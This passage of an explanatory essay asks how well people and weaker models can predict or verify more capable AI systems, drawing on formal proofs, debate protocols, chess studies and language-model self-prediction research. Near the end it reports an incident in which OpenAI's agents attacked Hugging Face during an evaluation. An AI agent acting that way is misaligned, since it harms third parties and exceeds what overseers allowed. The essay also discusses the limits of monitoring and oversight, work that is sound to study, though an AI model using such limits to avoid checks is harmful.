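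Without a Lean proof, experts must check the work themselves, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. A Lean proof could show that such a theorem is true even if no human could follow the paper.

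OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August, all with Lean proofs. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes an OpenAI statement that the model wrote these proofs too. This doesn't make them less reliable, because Lean checks the steps regardless of who wrote them. According to Quartz (2026), the proofs never use "sorry", the word that Lean accepts in place of a missing step.

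Producing a checkable proof may also take less time than finding the result. OpenAI said that its model spent about 88 hours on its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17 hours.

Somebody still has to check that the Lean statement means what people think it means. Suppose a model outputs a Lean file as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the file defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof is then trivial, since any even number n is 1 + (n − 1). Lean would accept the proof, which is correct but proves a different statement. A person who could never have proved the real conjecture could notice the mistake by reading the definition, but definitions in modern mathematics can be much harder to read.

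A correct proof may also be less original than it looks. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

### Correct answers and later actions

A check covers only what the question specifies. A program proven to sort every list correctly could still send each list to a stranger. If a hospital asks for a staff schedule that meets 50 rules, thousands of schedules may qualify, and the system could choose among them for reasons unrelated to the rules.

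Even a correct answer to a precise question can do harm. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Someone who asks for the factors of such a number can check them by multiplication, but the factors may also let her read another person's messages.

A correct answer also doesn't show what the system will do next. The system may have factored 1,000 numbers correctly and still give a false answer to the next request, or do something other than factoring. An output filter can block any factors that fail the multiplication test, but the designer can't tell in advance whether the system will answer.

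Most actions don't come with such a test. Irving and colleagues note that a system controlling a robot would need a separate debate for every action, and they propose holding debates only during training. The judge would never examine the robot's actions once it is in use, so people would have to infer statistically from its training record that those actions will be acceptable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would continue the debates after training, but without human judges, and would trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. That protects people only if Bob is able and willing to object when Alice is wrong.

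## What have experiments with stronger players and models shown?

How well people can predict an agent's actions matters when nobody can check them one by one. In chess experiments, weaker players predict most of a stronger program's moves in ordinary positions but only a minority in positions chosen to be hard. Experiments with language models are harder to interpret because few involve an agent clearly more capable than its observer.

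### A network that imitates Stockfish

According to the imitation argument, anyone who could foresee all of a stronger player's moves could play as well as that player. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, although they aimed to find out whether a program could play strong chess without looking ahead. They used Stockfish, a leading chess program that does look ahead, to produce about 15 billion ratings, covering every legal move in positions from 10 million online games. They then trained neural networks to predict the rating from the position and the move alone. Each network plays the move with the highest predicted rating, so every move it makes is also a guess at Stockfish's choice.

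They compared three sizes of network on positions from 1,000 other games and in a tournament. The last column below is the share of points that the tournament ratings imply against Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a point:

| Player | Stockfish's moves matched | Puzzles solved | Rating | Expected score against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 64.2% | 85.5% | 2007 | 2% |
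| 136 million parameters | 68.5% | 92.1% | 2224 | 6% |
| 270 million parameters | 69.4% | 93.5% | 2299 | 9% |
| Stockfish | 100% | 99.1% | 2706 | 50% |

The better a network predicts Stockfish, the better it plays, as expected from the imitation argument. The networks had fixed sizes, unlike the lookup tables in Hibbard's experiments, which grew when they won.

The imitation argument would allow much better prediction than this. Suppose again that games last 40 moves and that guesses are independent, with accuracy p on each move. In games where the largest network matches every move, Stockfish is in effect playing itself, and the network should score half the points. Its total score is only 9 percent, so

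p⁴⁰ / 2 ≤ 0.09, so p ≤ 0.96.

The network's actual accuracy of 69 percent is far below this limit. It chooses a different move from Stockfish about 12 times in 40 moves, and most of these differences must do little harm, since it would otherwise score almost nothing. Chess masters who studied its games found that in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

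Many of the other mismatches probably occur where several moves are about equally good. When a win is certain, for example, a network may give several moves the same top rating and choose among them more or less arbitrarily. In one game, the smallest network chose a checkmate in five moves over a checkmate in three, but a prediction that it would win would still have been correct.

The share of moves matched is therefore a poor measure of how much a predictor is missing. In another comparison, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of equal size on the same million games. One learned to evaluate positions and matched 58.5 percent of Stockfish's moves. Another learned only which move Stockfish had chosen and matched 56.7 percent. They differed by less than 2 percentage points, but the first network's playing rating was 257 points higher, so it would score about 81 percent against the second.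 The second network matched the fewest moves of any in the comparison, even though it was trained directly to predict them. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because a chosen move contains less information than the evaluations behind it.

The networks had a lot of help that a weaker player would not normally get. A single computer would have needed about 8,680 days to produce all the ratings they learned from, and 14.7 percent of the test positions also appeared in the training data. After training, however, the largest network could approximate Stockfish's search, though imperfectly, in an average of 57 milliseconds per move, compared with about 1.5 seconds for Stockfish in this setup.

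### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched it for concepts that people might not have. They represented each concept as a pattern in AlphaZero's internal calculations and kept those that fitted its own games better than human ones. They then found positions that illustrated each concept.

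Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, began by choosing a move in 12 or 16 of these positions. Next they studied AlphaZero's move in each position and the continuation it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
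| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they found 13 of 52 moves (25 percent) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47 percent) after it. The initial 25 percent is much lower than the largest network's 69 percent, but the positions were far harder. Schut and colleagues had searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The low score fits the idea that a weaker player's errors cluster in difficult positions.

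In one of them, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

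So at least some of AlphaZero's concepts are hard to foresee but easy enough for experts to appreciate, which means they are not strongly uncontainable in Yudkowsky's sense. The study can't show how common such concepts are, because a step meant to ensure that they were teachable removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The grandmasters therefore never saw the ones that were hardest to teach.

The sample of four grandmasters was also very small, and no grandmaster practiced on unrelated positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. But the scores may understate how well the players could predict AlphaZero, because the task was to find the best move. An earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that in the last round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's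 move in their notes but chose a different one.

### Language models that predict themselves

A novice can predict a chess program by running a copy of it. A language model has, in effect, a copy of itself available. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps a model predict its own answers. They described a prompt to the model and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter or, if the answer was a number, whether it would be even. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

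They trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's. They also did this the other way round. On new kinds of prompts, the models predicted correctly this often:

| Model being predicted | By itself | By the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama but still predicted Llama's behavior less accurately than Llama did. More data would probably not have helped much. When Binder and colleagues varied the amount, GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples. They also changed GPT-4o's own behavior by retraining it on a third model's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent,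 so it was not merely repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model partly works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. If so, the advantage should disappear when the answer is too long to work out this way, and it did. When asked to predict the tone of a movie review they would write, or the name of a main character in a story, the models did no better than always guessing the most common result. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5 percent of the time.

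These failures matter because an overseer is more likely to ask how a model will handle long tasks or whether it will yield to pressure than to ask about the second letter of a word. Binder and colleagues point out that she could answer the simple questions by running the model.

Later results are mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models also explain their own internal workings better than other models can, even more capable ones, and that a more similar model gives better explanations. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models (the temperature setting controls how random a model's outputs are). *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what language models say about themselves is generic.

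A model's explanations can still help others predict its behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models' predictions of a model's behavior were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate after they read its explanations. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a predictor model can make its prediction without using the explanation it receives, in which case its accuracy is little evidence about the explanation.

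### More capable models can be easier to predict

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), experimenters asked models for probabilities, inferred a single underlying belief from the answers, and used that belief to predict the models' decisions. For instance, a model that thinks rain is 70 percent likely should accept an even bet on rain. The inferred belief accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the responses of highly capable models, and for much less in weaker ones. Yampolskiy suggested that an observer's surprise grows with the gap in intelligence, but this result is closer to the opposite.

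One would expect this if capable agents act more consistently on what they believe and want. A blundering chess player is hard to predict even for someone who knows what he is trying to do. However, the experimenters wrote the choices themselves, so the study did not test whether a capable model would come up with an option nobody had considered.

Training can also make a model easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow rules it had stated itself. Another model's accuracy in predicting it rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent, even when the predictor couldn't see the rules.

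An AI system may also be hard to predict just because it is unfamiliar. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, found that people's predictions were, on average, substantially more accurate for other people's choices than for an AI's. Participants assumed to a similar degree that other people and the AI would choose as they themselves would, an assumption that evidently works better for people. This difference in accuracy could arise without the AI being more skilled than the participants.

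### Steady trends and surprising actions

Good average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises and predicted each other's moves on a numerical scale of escalation. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The predictions were often accurate but sometimes catastrophically wrong at the most important moments. GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated its opponents' aggression.

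In one game between Claude and GPT-5.2, a player signaled a move worth 175 points and then made a strategic nuclear threat, worth 850. An opponent that believed the signal would have been off by 675 points. If the opponent then predicted the next seven moves perfectly, its average error over the eight moves would be only about 84 points, slightly lower than Claude's.

The same contrast appears in AI development as a whole. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmark results into one capability index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A September 2026 estimate was 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so 13 more months at 15 points a year would give about 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

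Nobody could have used that trend to predict what a particular agent would do on a particular day. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and OpenAI did not find that they were probably responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

A surprising action doesn't prove that an agent is more skilled than the people overseeing it. In chess, both sides see the whole board and know every legal move, so when a grandmaster misses an idea in AlphaZero's play, the most likely explanation is a difference in skill. An agent working on the internet has more options than anyone can list, and it may find a strange one by chance without being especially clever. Even an obvious next step will surprise overseers if nobody is reading the agent's logs.

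Investigators could partly separate these causes. They could show people the full record up to the surprising action and ask what the agent will do next. If most people predict the action, the problem was poor monitoring. If they don't, investigators could put less capable agents in the same environment. If those agents do equally unexpected things, the richness of the environment is probably responsible. Greater skill is a better explanation if surprises become more common with more capable agents and less common with more capable observers.

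Each cause has a different remedy. Better logs help with poor monitoring, and fewer permissions make the environment less rich, but neither makes a weaker observer better at working out what a stronger agent will choose.

### Predictions in new situations

In these studies, only AlphaZero and Stockfish clearly outperform their observers, and only at chess. The language models answered short questions or played a simulated game, and their predictors were often models of similar ability. None of the experiments measures how well people can predict the actions of an agent that is better than they are at most kinds of work.

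A predictor that does well in tests may also fail when conditions change. When Ruoss and colleagues tried their smallest network on a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. They didn't measure how often it matched Stockfish in this version, but such a large drop suggests that it also became worse at judging which moves Stockfish would prefer.

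The problem remains even if the predictor has unlimited data on past behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two agents with different internal models of the world can behave identically in every situation observed so far, then make opposite decisions when someone intervenes. For example, an agent that has always shut down a machine when a warning light came on may believe that the light causes overheating, or only that the light is a sign of overheating. Its past behavior fits both beliefs equally well, but if it knows that an engineer has switched the light on by hand, it will shut the machine down if it holds the first belief and leave it running if it holds the second.
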